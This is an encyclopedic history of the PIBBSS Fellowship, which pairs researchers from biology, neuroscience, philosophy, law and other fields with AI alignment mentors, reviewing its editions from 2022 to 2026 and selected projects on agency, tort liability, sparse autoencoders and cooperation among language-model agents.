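# The PIBBSS Research Fellowship: bringing other sciences into AI alignment, 2022 to 2026

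## Why the fellowship was created and how it was meant to work

The PIBBSS Fellowship is a three-month research programme that pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, philosophy, economics and law with mentors in AI alignment. PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ started the fellowship with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. They announced the first edition in December 2021, for the summer of 2022. The organisation that runs the fellowship is now called Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship has kept the old name.

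AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their makers or users intend. A system can satisfy the objective its designers wrote down and still miss what they wanted. Quanta Magazine, for example, describes a machine that met its objectives by always driving backward. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, Ammann explained that this could become dangerous because AI systems keep getting more capable and people keep handing them more consequential decisions, while nobody has worked out how to make them reliably do what anyone wants.

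### The founding argument

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, wrote the fellowship's introductory post and credited its ideas to Ammann and TJ. The argument starts from the fact that the AI systems of most concern do not exist yet. Scientists normally propose a model and check it against what it describes, while engineers build something, watch it fail and try again. Neither method works directly on a machine that nobody has built, and if the machine is powerful enough, the first failure may leave no chance of a second try. Shimi had earlier compared the problem to curing a disease that has not appeared yet, with no patients to examine and no drug trials to run.

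Ordinary experiments on present AI systems can still produce knowledge useful for alignment, but somebody then has to argue that it applies to future systems, a step that most sciences can skip. This difficulty has persisted through several generations of models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were still asking what technical research done today would help developers make their future systems safe.

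Researchers can still compare future AI with complex systems that already exist. Shimi illustrated this with the work of Arik Kershenbaum, a zoologist who wrote a book about what alien life might be like. Kershenbaum has no aliens to study, so he reasons from natural selection, which he finds constrains what organisms do far more than what they look like. He can therefore say more precisely how aliens would behave than how they would look. Alignment researchers might reason about future AI in the same way, because evolution, brains, languages and societies all have properties that matter in AI. They adapt, learn and withstand disturbance, and some of them pursue goals.

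Alignment researchers were borrowing like this well before the fellowship. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution as a model for one way training could go wrong. Evolution is a search process that selects organisms for spreading their genes. It produced humans, who search for ways to reach their own goals, which often aren't to spread their genes. Training is also a search process, and it selects neural networks for scoring well on an objective. It too might produce a network that does its own searching, called a mesa-optimiser, with a goal that differs from the one training rewarded.

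Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, draws on neuroscience, for instance to ask how values get into a human brain. He takes the comparison between brains and AI almost literally, because he thinks the first very general AI might work like a brain.

Borrowing from other fields was already common in alignment, but Shimi argued that a fellowship was needed because borrowing is hard to do well. The argument used Ammann's notion of epistemic translation, which means carrying a finding from one field into another while checking where the comparison between the two holds and where it breaks. This requires someone to know both the other field and alignment in detail, spot which ideas they share, and think the comparison through far enough to find its limits. Byrnes more or less taught himself neuroscience to do it. Most alignment researchers don't have the time, so they miss good comparisons,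 drop them or develop them badly. Experts in the other fields mostly haven't heard of alignment, and nothing in their careers rewards them for learning it.

In *nora's shortform*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ammann had described this shortage as a kind of market failure. Researchers take less risk by working on topics their colleagues already find interesting than by exploring a body of knowledge that may yield nothing. Exchanges between disciplines are also harder, partly because each has its own language. A computer scientist may know that political philosophers have thought hard about justice, but have no use for their work until somebody puts the central ideas into mathematics.

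### The design

The fellowship was meant to pair two people who each had half of the necessary expertise. The fellow would bring graduate-level research experience in the other field, and the mentor would bring knowledge of alignment. Fellows would work full-time for 12 weeks on a stipend of $3,000 a month, from anywhere in the world or from a shared residency. Two retreats in Europe, regular talks and support sessions with the organisers would provide what the fellows lacked. The stipend solved the incentive problem for the fellow, at least for a summer, and the mentor got an expert's help on a question they already cared about.

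That last point explains the unusual rule that mentors, rather than fellows, were to propose the projects. Shimi described this as letting demand drive supply, because an alignment researcher knows which gaps in the field cause problems, whereas a newcomer with a favourite theory may look for a place to apply it.

The PIBBSS bet, as the organisers call it, is that studying intelligent behaviour in natural and social systems can help solve alignment problems. Ammann explained on The Cognitive Revolution that the bet rests on the assumption that similar principles govern intelligent behaviour, at least to some extent, across all systems and scales. She compared the approach with two more established ones, each with its own assumption.

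- **Prosaic alignment** is alignment work on systems built with present machine-learning methods. It assumes that future systems will resemble these in the ways that matter. Much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it computes an answer, belongs here.
- **Agent foundations** is theoretical work on what agency, goals and optimisation are. Much of it starts from an idealised rational agent, on the assumption that very capable systems will behave roughly like one, or that the ideal is at least a good place to begin.

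The approaches overlap. Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to understand densely connected networks, and Ammann saw their methods as candidates for interpretability work on existing models. But the case for a third approach is clearest when the form of future AI is unknown. *The space of systems and the space of maps*, a post that draws on ideas from Ammann and the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, argues that one good bet in that situation is to look for descriptions general enough to cover whatever form dangerous AI might take.

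Ammann's test for whether a principle is that general is convergence. Every comparison deserves suspicion, but a feature that several independent comparisons point to deserves more confidence than one that appears in a single comparison. The comparisons may not be independent, though. Natural selection produced both brains and ecosystems, and economies consist of people with brains. A feature that all three share may result from their common origin and have no bearing on a machine with a different one. So the test can rank comparisons against each other, but it can't show whether the bet is sound.

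### What a project was supposed to look like

The introductory post included four sample proposals, of which Kulveit's best shows what the organisers had in mind. Ecologists have long puzzled over why the tropics hold so many more species than colder regions, and some explain it by the amount of energy flowing through the ecosystem. The proposal adds that in energy-rich places such as rainforests, many organisms get their energy in fairly simple ways, whereas places where energy is scarce have fewer species, several of which show a more general intelligence in finding food.

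Alignment researchers had a dispute of a similar shape. Some expected advanced AI to arrive as a few general agents, others as an ecosystem of specialised services, and the two futures call for different precautions. The proposal asked a fellow from systems ecology to take three steps:

1. Find out whether the pattern holds beyond the rainforest, in deserts, mountains and seas.
2. Check whether the existing formal models that connect energy flow, metabolic rate and biodiversity can also describe how specialised each organism's way of getting energy is.
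3. Ask whether those models say anything about how computing power and economic incentives affect which is more efficient, specialised services or integrated agents.

If computing power corresponds to energy, the pattern suggests that abundance favours many narrow systems and scarcity favours a few general ones. This prediction is more definite than most analogies provide. It might fail because a company that has trained one general model can run copies of it in a thousand different jobs, whereas a jaguar can't be copied into a pollinator's niche. Whether narrow systems win then depends on what it costs to train and run a model, and nothing in a rainforest obviously corresponds to that. A fellow who established this much would have done useful work even if the prediction failed.

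Ammann later ran into a more basic form of the same difficulty. Ecological models typically have organisms competing for space and resources. On The Cognitive Revolution, she asked what the environment is when language models interact, and what they are competing for. Ecologists are also used to tracking animals in the field, but AI needed a more computational kind of ecology, which she said hardly existed.

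The other three samples came from further afield:

- **Evolutionary biology.** TJ asked why living things withstand mutation so well. Random search may tend to land on robust designs simply because there are so many of them, or evolution may select for robustness directly. The answer might help in training AI systems that stay safe under disturbance and accept correction.
- **Cognitive science.** A proposal credited to the philosopher Patrick Butlin concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It is the dominant account of human and animal behaviour as well as a way of building AI, so it is tempting to think of people and such machines as the same kind of thing. Butlin's proposal pointed to preliminary evidence that the account falls short when people learn from each other's praise and blame, which is close to how people would like to teach AI systems.
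- **Sociolinguistics.** The last proposal asked how languages admit new words and concepts while staying stable enough to use, and what large language models might do to that balance.

Some of these come much closer than others to a result an alignment researcher could use. Butlin's question casts doubt on an assumption people in the field were already making, so either answer would matter. The linguistic one seems closer to a reading list.

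### What the organisers expected to go wrong

The post also covered how the plan might fail. The first worry was that fellows would produce shallow analogies that were useless or even confusing. Shimi's example was forecasts that use biology to estimate when advanced AI will arrive, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked. According to the post, the fellow would know enough about the source field to expose a superficial likeness, the mentor would catch mistakes about AI, and their colleagues on both sides would catch the rest.

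This reply is fair for errors of fact but weaker for errors in the comparison itself, because the mentor proposed the project and presumably hopes it will work, and few outsiders know both fields well enough to referee. Ammann had made much the same point in her notes, where she argued that interdisciplinary work can only be as good as the research community's ways of catching errors. The 2023 edition provided some evidence on each side. According to Ammann and Dusan Nesic, who ran it, one fellow learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into interpretability, which is how the check was meant to work. A handful of fellows had no mentor. The organisers set a high bar for these cases and thought they went well, but these fellows lacked half of the original safeguard.

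Another problem was telling deep analogies from shallow ones before spending a summer on them. The post proposed relying on the mentors' judgment. If an alignment researcher was excited enough to give time to a project, that would serve as a proxy for its expected value. The post added that exploring through a short fellowship takes few resources, and that a few successes would make up for many failures.

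Excitement is a poor measure of depth, though. According to the post, most alignment researchers don't know the source fields well, so they are badly placed to judge which comparisons will hold. The rule also filters out any comparison that nobody in alignment has thought of, and Ammann's case for interdisciplinary work had relied heavily on such blind spots. The programme has since loosened the rule. *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship*, the call for the edition that began in November 2026, tells applicants that they don't need a project in mind, because the organisers help match them with a mentor and develop a project during the interviews. Fellows therefore have a say while the project is being developed, when knowledge of the source field matters most. The argument that exploration takes few resources holds up better, provided that somebody can recognise the successes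 afterwards.

The last worry was that researchers from such different fields would fail to understand each other. The post offered no safeguard beyond the programme itself. According to the post, interdisciplinary research is hard, and the fellowship existed partly to find out how hard. This was candid, and it made the first edition an experiment. But the post did not specify any result that would have counted against the idea, so almost any summer's results could be seen as encouraging.

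### Which way the insight flows

One commenter on the post thought alignment research was more likely to inform the design of governments than the reverse, because AI is easier to experiment on and the people in that field think more clearly. The commenter argued that democracy is supposed to align a superhuman entity with the will of the people, and that it fails in ways alignment researchers would recognise. In the commenter's view, politicians chase the approval of poorly informed voters instead of serving them, much like an AI system that only appears to be aligned, and parties and bureaucracies develop goals of their own, like mesa-optimisers.

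Koen Holtman replied that people on the forum almost always used this analogy to tell stories about failure, whereas he wanted to draw safety mechanisms from it. He pointed to his own paper, *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021), which starts from a company that cares about the law as well as its profits. The company employs compliance officers, who block illegal proposals even when this reduces profit. Holtman gives the same job to software. In his example, an AI system that places advertisements first lists every advertisement it could show. A separate program, using rules that programmers and lawyers have written by hand, removes the illegal ones, such as gambling advertisements aimed at minors. The system then scores the remaining advertisements for profit and picks the best.

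Institutions can therefore teach AI designers something, and this example is concrete enough to build. Holtman notes that companies routinely deploy designs like this, so the comparison mainly provided a plain way to demand a safeguard rather than a new safeguard. The filter also depends on an accurate description of each proposed action, which is hard to guarantee when a system is much more capable than the advertising system in the example.

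The commenter's remark about experiments challenges the founding argument more directly than Holtman's reply acknowledged. If experiments on AI are easy, there is less reason to turn to biology and society. But they are easy only on existing systems, and Shimi's argument was about systems that don't exist yet.

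## The first edition, 2022

The first fellowship was larger than its organisers had planned. In January 2022, Anna Gajdova wrote in *PIBBSS Fellowship* (2022) that they expected to interview 20 to 40 people and accept 5 to 15. To widen the pool, the organisers extended the deadline and offered $500 for referring a successful applicant, or $100 for referring one who reached an interview. They received 121 applications, invited about 60 applicants to do work tasks, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20.

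By the organisers' approximate count, the fellows came from these fields:

- philosophy, mostly formal philosophy and philosophy of science: 5
- physics, complex systems and network theory: 4
- neuroscience and computational cognitive science: 4
- biology, including evolutionary biology and genomics: 3
- economics: 2
- chemistry: 1
- computational social science: 1

Most fellows were new to the subject, as intended. Six had almost no earlier exposure to AI risk, ten knew of it but hadn't encountered the technical discussions, and four had technical exposure.

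The first fellowship covered the social sciences thinly, although the programme's name includes "social systems". The call for applications, *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, had asked for people from legal theory and political economy, among other fields. Judging from the applications, the organisers thought they had done badly at reaching legal and political theorists, institutional economists and sociologists, and they called this a missed opportunity. Those disciplines might have supplied ideas like Holtman's compliance officers.

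### The programme

The fellowship ran from mid-June to early September. The 20 fellows had 14 mentors and received the promised stipend. Before it started, the fellows spent six weeks in a reading group that introduced them to AI risk.

The organisers later opened the reading group to outsiders. In May 2023 Ammann and a co-author who posts as particlemania announced *Key Phenomena in AI Risk*, a seven-week version for people from fields such as philosophy, biology and the social sciences. Its curriculum focuses on what can go wrong when a system optimises for the wrong thing, and mostly avoids taking sides on how to prevent it. *Announcing new round of Key Phenomena in AI Risk* advertised eight weeks of free online sessions from November 2023, each with 90 minutes of discussion and at least two hours of reading. The organisers hoped to run the group about three times a year.

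The 2022 fellows first met at a retreat outside Oxford. They attended introductions to information theory and reinforcement learning, and sessions on how to reason about systems that don't exist yet and how to tell where an analogy stops holding. Fellows then worked mostly remotely, though they could use a shared office in Prague. The organisers checked in weekly and invited a speaker about every two weeks, including the biologist Michael Levin, who spoke about agency at different levels of living systems.

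A second retreat, near Prague, took place a few weeks before the fellowship ended. Fellows presented their work for criticism and practised finding the exact point a disagreement depended on. One disagreement was about whether representations play a fundamentally different role in human thought than in the workings of a cell.

### What the organisers counted

In December 2022 the organisers published a review of the summer. They judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research programmes. They also believed that 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment, and expected some of them to keep contributing to the field. One concern before the programme was that people from such distant fields might not stay in alignment. The organisers saw no sign of this, but said it was largely too early to tell.

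They estimated that the programme had a significant counterfactual impact on 12 fellows, meaning an impact that would not have happened without it. They based this on how little many fellows had known about AI risk beforehand, and on some having since changed their research, taken jobs or begun helping the field to grow. This is reasonable as a first guess, but someone who applies for a summer of alignment research is already curious about it and might have found another way in. About 20 people were interviewed but did not become fellows. Asking them a year later what they were working on would have given a rough comparison.

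The mentor figures are the firmest of these because they come from a survey, which 10 of the 14 mentors answered. Eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and six of those said it was better. Even if the four who did not answer had all been disappointed, a majority of the mentors would still have been satisfied. The mentors mainly valued new perspectives on their own research questions, contact with possible collaborators, and progress on the project. The organisers counted between three and five long-term collaborations that came out of the summer.

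The organisers' analysis of the research is more informative about whether the projects made AI safer, since a mentor can find a summer well spent even if the project did not.

### Where translation worked and where it didn't

The organisers sorted the projects into six areas. Their numbers are again approximate:

| Area | Fellows | Projects | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 4 | What agency, optimisation and cognition are |
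| Alignment of complex systems | 4 | 3 | Adaptive behaviour in systems of many kinds and sizes |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 2 | How minds work, and whether digital ones could matter morally |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | 5 | Theory for present machine-learning methods, such as interpretability, value learning and deception |
| Social and ethical questions in machine learning | 2 | 2 | Effects of AI on knowledge, and conflicts between values in research |
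| Experimental prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 | Machine-learning experiments and engineering |

Fellows working on agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds made valuable progress most consistently. The organisers thought this was because the fellows' own disciplines already studied the questions in these areas. A philosopher who works on decision theory and an alignment researcher who wants to know what a goal is share most of their concepts, so they can talk to each other almost at once. The programme only had to nudge the fellow towards the versions of a question that matter for alignment.

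These projects built up research momentum most consistently, but only about half of them did so, or four or five out of nine. Their benefit to alignment is also mostly indirect. A better theory of agency might help people foresee how an AI system will behave or specify what they want from it, but only after further work. If the projects were easier because a discipline was already asking the question, some of the research might have happened without the fellowship, and the programme's contribution would then have been to encourage it.

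Projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment went worst. Some did well, but results varied more than in other areas, and mentors were noticeably less excited. The organisers concluded that bringing ideas into this area often required building new concepts. Their example was evolutionary theory. To use it to explain something in deep learning, a researcher needs to know which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of training, and nobody has worked that out in enough detail. Natural selection acts on a population of organisms that reproduce and die, whereas training usually adjusts a single network repeatedly, so it is unclear whether "fitness" or "inheritance" refers to anything in training. A biologist can't settle this from biology alone, and the projects that succeeded tended to belong to fellows who already knew machine learning.

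With five projects, that pattern could easily be luck. The organisers also gave no success rate for this area to compare with the "about half" for conceptual projects, so the size of the gap is unknown. Still, the finding fits the founding argument about needing to know both fields. In prosaic work, a mentor's knowledge of machine learning apparently could not replace the fellow's own, and the organisers admitted that they had not taught the fellows enough.

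The difficulty with prosaic work mattered because the organisers thought this work was the most directly connected to practical ways of aligning AI. The PIBBSS approach therefore seemed easiest to pursue in areas where any practical benefit was furthest away. The organisers kept prosaic work in the programme and took the difficulty as a reason to prepare fellows better.

They had less to report on the four remaining fellows. They defended the two ethics projects as a way to bring philosophically careful views, including dissenting ones, into the discussion of AI risk. They conceded that many people already do experimental safety work, and that it can be used to justify research that mainly makes AI more capable. But they judged that the two fellows doing such work were alert to this.

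### The missing results

The organisers considered it perhaps the programme's most important failure that too little of the progress had reached the public in any form. They put this down partly to academic incentives. A fellow who hopes for a university career has reason to save results for a journal article, which takes far longer than a forum post and delays criticism from other alignment researchers. Outside commitments could also reduce the time a fellow gave to the project or influence the choice of topic. Fellows with little research experience struggled more because they needed more structure than the programme gave them.

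The review named three pieces of work that the organisers were particularly excited about:

- how brains shape their own rewards
- a dynamical-systems view of goal-directed behaviour
- how well people could withstand manipulation by future AI systems

It linked to none of them. One reader asked why, and another guessed from the admission about output that there was nothing to link to yet.

The organisers replied that they had written the review for people who run similar programmes and had deliberately left out individual projects. They said some teams had published and others had sent manuscripts to academic venues. Others were still working or wanted to check that their results were sound or safe to release, and some projects had only been meant to inform the mentor's own research. The organisers didn't want to overrule fellows and mentors on when and how to publish. They offered to discuss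 a more detailed evaluation privately with anyone assessing the programme.

Those are respectable reasons to keep any single project private, but together they meant that readers had to take the "6 to 10" on trust, because the review did not identify the projects it counted or define interesting progress. The private offer could help a funder, but not the alignment researchers whose criticism was supposed to catch bad analogies.

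### Goal-directed behaviour as a dynamical system

The organisers' reply did point to one team that had shared its work on the dynamical-systems project. Daniel Herrmann and another PhD student in logic and philosophy of science spent the summer working with Abram Demski and another alignment researcher. In June the four published *Formal philosophy and alignment possible projects* (2022), in which they set out five ideas and asked readers which looked most promising. One idea concerned human preferences, which are so inconsistent and changeable that there may be no true answer for an AI system to infer. In August they published *Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* (2022), which described their first attempt at another of the five ideas.

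The standard theory of rational choice holds that an agent should maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent weights the value of each possible outcome by how likely it seems, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. But this predicts very little about what will happen in the world. An agent with deluded beliefs can follow the theory perfectly and fail at everything. And for many systems, an observer can invent beliefs and desires that make whatever they do optimal, for example by assuming that a rock wants to sit still.

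To get predictions, the team used a definition of optimisation by Alex Flint, another alignment researcher. A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule for how the system moves between them, and an attractor is a group of states it tends to end up in. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, and rolls back if nudged. Flint calls a system optimising, roughly, if it heads for a small target in this way. The rock does not qualify because its target is no smaller than the whole range of states it could be in. Optimisation also comes in degrees. A more robust optimiser reaches its target from more starting points and despite more disturbance.

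The team wanted to prove that the two ideas connect, so that an expected-utility maximiser becomes a more robust optimiser as it gets more actions to choose from. They began by treating every path the system might take through its states as a possible history of the world. They gave probabilities to sets of paths and a utility to each single path. Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory then gives the desirability of any event *p*, such as reaching the target, by splitting it into the different ways *pᵢ* it could come about:

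Des(*p*) = Σ Des(*pᵢ*) · P(*pᵢ* | *p*)

This is the average desirability of those ways, weighted by how likely each is if the event happens. (The post's formula reverses the conditional probability, but its wording describes the same average.) The best action is then the one that makes the most desirable event come true.

They had not proved the theorem by August. One obstacle was defining an "action" in this picture. The agent might choose between sets of paths, change the rule by which the system moves, or be a part of the system whose shape affects where everything goes. Another obstacle was Flint's requirement that the target be small. The natural way to measure size here is by probability, so a small target is an unlikely one. But an observer who knows a good optimiser is at work expects it to hit the target, which makes the target likely and therefore large.

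A commenter suggested measuring how likely the target would be with no agent present, or with one that acted at random. The team agreed that this could work in some cases, but said the probabilities without the agent can sometimes be hard to specify. They were more comfortable than Flint with the idea that optimisation depends on the observer. In their view, only one path actually happens, and possibilities and probabilities belong to an observer's model of the world.

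PIBBSS also supported later work on a closely related problem. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that treating something as an agent is a stance an observer can choose to take. In the paper, the observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and imagines an environment that the system might "believe" it is in and an event that counts as success. If the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance of at least one success in that environment, the observer may attribute those beliefs and that goal to it.

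The attributed beliefs can change with experience almost as Bayes' rule requires, except that the observer has to update them as though the system had not yet succeeded, even if it has. This makes sense when the goal is to succeed at least once, because further effort only matters if the system hasn't yet succeeded.

McGregor and colleagues found that every system allows some attribution of this kind, though it may be trivial, such as one that places the system in an environment where success is impossible. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). For any deterministic system, including the rock, there is even an environment and a goal for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. So an observer who wants to predict anything by calling a system an "agent" has to add a further condition, and Flint's robustness is one candidate.

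## The editions of 2023 and 2024

The organisers set out to get more research finished and published in the second edition, which ran from June to September 2023. Fellows now had to hand in a report at the start, middle and end of each project. In each report they explained the research goal, the plan and how the work was supposed to reduce risk. They also wrote a pre-mortem, imagining that the project had failed and working out why. The programme ended with a public symposium, where fellows presented their projects to about 170 visitors.

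The 2023 cohort had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. They worked remotely for the first half of the summer and then spent six weeks together in Prague, where the organisers provided accommodation and a shared office. Most mentors had one fellow and some had two. The handful of fellows without a mentor helped with the field-wide shortage of experienced alignment researchers who have time to supervise newcomers.

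This time outsiders could judge the fellows' work for themselves by looking at the projects or watching the talks. In their retrospective, Ammann and Nesic listed every fellow's project by name. They recorded only one fellow who had submitted no written work, but marked only one paper as published.

Ammann and Nesic estimated that the average fellow also had about three years more research experience than in 2022, and the typical fellow was now a postdoc or near the end of a PhD. The two were much more excited about this cohort's research, and they believed that more fellows had moved into AI risk because of the programme, though they gave no count. The reports, the residency and the more experienced fellows all came in the same year, so it's hard to tell which of them led to the improvement.

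### Suing over a disaster that didn't happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and the only lawyer in the cohort, wrote the published paper. He had known about AI risk for over a decade but had long thought of it as a technical problem, he explained in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). He used the fellowship to study what tort law could do about it. Tort law covers most lawsuits between private parties that aren't about a broken contract, such as lawsuits over car accidents.

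Weil argued that US law gives AI companies too little reason to be careful because it doesn't make them pay for enough of the harm they cause. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he wrote that a victim currently has to prove negligence, that is, that the company failed to take reasonable care. He would replace this with strict liability, under which the company pays even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gave the examples of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand and a person who sets off dynamite nearby.

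Strict liability doesn't help with the worst outcomes, because nobody can sue after human extinction. Even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company responsible and leave most victims unpaid. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposed making companies pay for these risks before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, the company would also pay for the catastrophe it had risked.

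On AXRP, Weil gave the example of a system that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. With a world population of eight billion, the expected number of deaths is:

(1/10,000 × 1,000,000) + (1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000) = 100 + 8,000 = 8,100

US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they write regulations. At that value, the risk the company had imposed amounted to $81 billion. Courts would spread this sum over the cases in which victims can collect damages.

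The main attraction is that the government doesn't need to know how to make AI safe. Companies, which have most of the expertise, would have to decide for themselves whether to release a system now or wait six months for better interpretability tools. Daniel Filan, the host, asked whether juries could do such calculations. Weil answered that juries could be quite inaccurate so long as they weren't biased in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average.

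The size of the awards is a bigger problem. Weil understood that insurance policies are currently limited to around $10 billion, so a single accident could lead to damages that no insurer would cover. A very large company might pay them, but a small one would go bankrupt, which is the problem Weil set out to solve. The scheme also works only if companies expect smaller accidents to come first, because a system that behaved well until it caused a catastrophe would never give anyone grounds to sue.

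Weil also saw a political obstacle, since legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. He was mildly optimistic that judges would adopt strict liability for AI on their own, but thought his version of punitive damages would probably need legislation, because current law requires malice or recklessness. Another obstacle is that in almost every state, nobody can sue for what a victim's life was worth to the victim. Taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. Weil doubted that judges would read it so literally, but he wanted states to change it.

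Other legal scholars, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the central problem, that AI companies put other people at risk. In February 2026, Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil would make the same case and propose that companies carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous. By then he regularly advised legislators and sat on the board of Principles of Intelligence.

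Nearly everything in the proposal came from Weil's field. He taught tort law and had worked on climate policy, where economists use carbon taxes to make polluters pay for the harm they cause. His mentor, Alan Chan, helped him with the technical side of AI. The fellowship's design therefore worked as intended, but the project hardly tested the PIBBSS bet. Tort law applies to AI companies just as it does to other companies, so Weil had no comparison between natural and artificial intelligence to check. He said that he could in principle have written the paper without mentioning AI.

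### Ants and neurons

Matthew Lutz's project was much closer to the original idea. Lutz had studied the collective behavior of predatory army ants, and he wanted to know whether groups of AI systems could also develop abilities and failures that their individual members lack. He ran experiments to see what a group of language models might do that a single, more powerful model could not. This was a good question to take from the study of ants, but Ammann and Nesic did not report an answer to it.

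The fellow who found that neuroscience methods don't carry over one to one thought some might turn out to be worthless for interpretability, but that neural population geometry was promising. This method looks for shapes in the combined activity of many neurons. The fellow recommended using it alongside the methods that interpretability researchers already had.

Most of the 2023 projects, like these two, drew on natural systems, although PIBBSS had also invited sociologists and linguists. Only about four of the 18 projects were mainly about law, social norms, trust or governance. Ammann and Nesic still thought social systems had lessons to offer, but said they had gained more traction with people in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory. The organisers had already regretted missing legal and political theorists in 2022, and the small number of social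 projects in 2023 suggests that an open invitation wasn't enough to attract researchers from these fields.

### The move to London

In 2024 the fellows spent the full three months together at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety researchers. The organisers hired a programme director, Clem Von Stengel, who arranged extra events with researchers in the city. Fellows liked being surrounded by people working on the same problems.

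The fellowship had no closing retreat that summer because the budget was tight. In its retrospective, PIBBSS admitted that it had underestimated the importance of a clean ending, and it listed a more cohesive cohort among the things to improve. Fellows had also asked for continued help after the programme and more technical support for experiments.

Mentors were mostly pleased. Six of the eight who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10, and eight of nine said they were somewhat or pretty likely to mentor again. A majority found mentoring more useful than their usual work. PIBBSS didn't say how many mentors it had asked, and with numbers this small, one or two unhappy mentors who didn't reply could noticeably lower these proportions. One mentor described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (the study of the mechanisms inside a neural network), which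 is respectable for a summer's work.

PIBBSS reported that the fellows were again more senior than the year before and that more of their work was ready to publish. It listed 12 projects, including one by a part-time fellow and one by Shaun Raviv, a journalist who spent the summer learning about AI safety so he could write about it.

### Features that occur together

Matthew Clarke came from cancer research. He had used computer models of biological networks to look for better combinations of breast cancer treatments, and later to predict how tumours become resistant to radiotherapy. At PIBBSS he studied sparse autoencoders, then among the most popular tools in interpretability.

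A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity by adding a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, stands for one concept. If so, they could use the features to identify what the model is representing.

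This is easiest if the features are independent. Clarke, working with Hardik Bhatnagar and Joseph Bloom, tested whether they are in GPT-2 Small, a language model that was old and very small by 2024 standards. They looked for features that were active together more often than chance would produce. The pattern was heavy-tailed, meaning that a few features occurred together far more often than the rest.

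These features formed clusters that made sense as groups. *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (Clarke, 2024) describes one cluster that covered the days of the week and another that tracked the position in a web address. A researcher who looked at one feature from the second cluster might see only that it responds to some piece of an address, while the whole cluster shows that the model tracks how far along the address it is.

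How much this matters for interpretability is less clear. Clarke wrote in the same abstract that only some of the clusters could be understood one feature at a time, but concluded in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* that features remained "largely independently interpretable" even within clusters. The clusters also became smaller and rarer as the autoencoder's number of features grew. Clarke thought this was probably because broad features split into narrower ones that no longer needed to be combined. PIBBSS's claim that the work challenged basic assumptions about sparse autoencoders is fair only for small ones.

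Later research cast doubt on the longer list as a solution. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) applied a second autoencoder to the features found by the first and showed that many could be broken down further. So features that rarely occur together aren't necessarily the basic units of a model's computation. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trained autoencoders to avoid features that break down in this way, and used co-occurrence as one measure of success. The resulting features were harder to divide, but the error in rebuilding the model's activity rose by 9.3%.

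It's harder to say what cancer research contributed. PIBBSS credited Clarke with bringing scientific rigour, and Clarke described the new work as combining earlier interests in computational modelling and complex systems. Someone who has studied combinations of drugs may well be quicker to ask whether features work in combination. But the result doesn't rely on any fact about tumours, so Clarke seems to have brought habits and skills from the field more than ideas. He stayed in AI safety and was a lead author on *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025), which compared seven ways to stop a model from picking up bad behaviour more widely than its developers intended.

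### Generosity over ten generations

Aron Vallinder's project drew much more on another field, cultural evolution, the study of how norms spread as people copy one another. People often help strangers they will never meet again, and one explanation is indirect reciprocity, in which people who help others gain a good reputation that makes third parties more likely to help them. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether norms of indirect reciprocity would also develop among language models.

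They used the Donor Game, a standard experiment on reputation:

1. Twelve copies of the same model each start with 10 units of a resource and write a strategy.
2. In each of 12 rounds, the copies form pairs. One gives away as much as it likes, and its partner receives double that amount.
3. The donor sees what its partner gave in the last round, what that partner's recipient had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds back. No pair ever meets twice.
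4. The richest half survive. New copies replace the rest and write their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores.
5. The process continues for 10 generations.

Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each copy does better in the short run by keeping its resources. In the simplest theory, a norm of giving only to those with a good record can withstand free riders if

*q* × *b* > *c*

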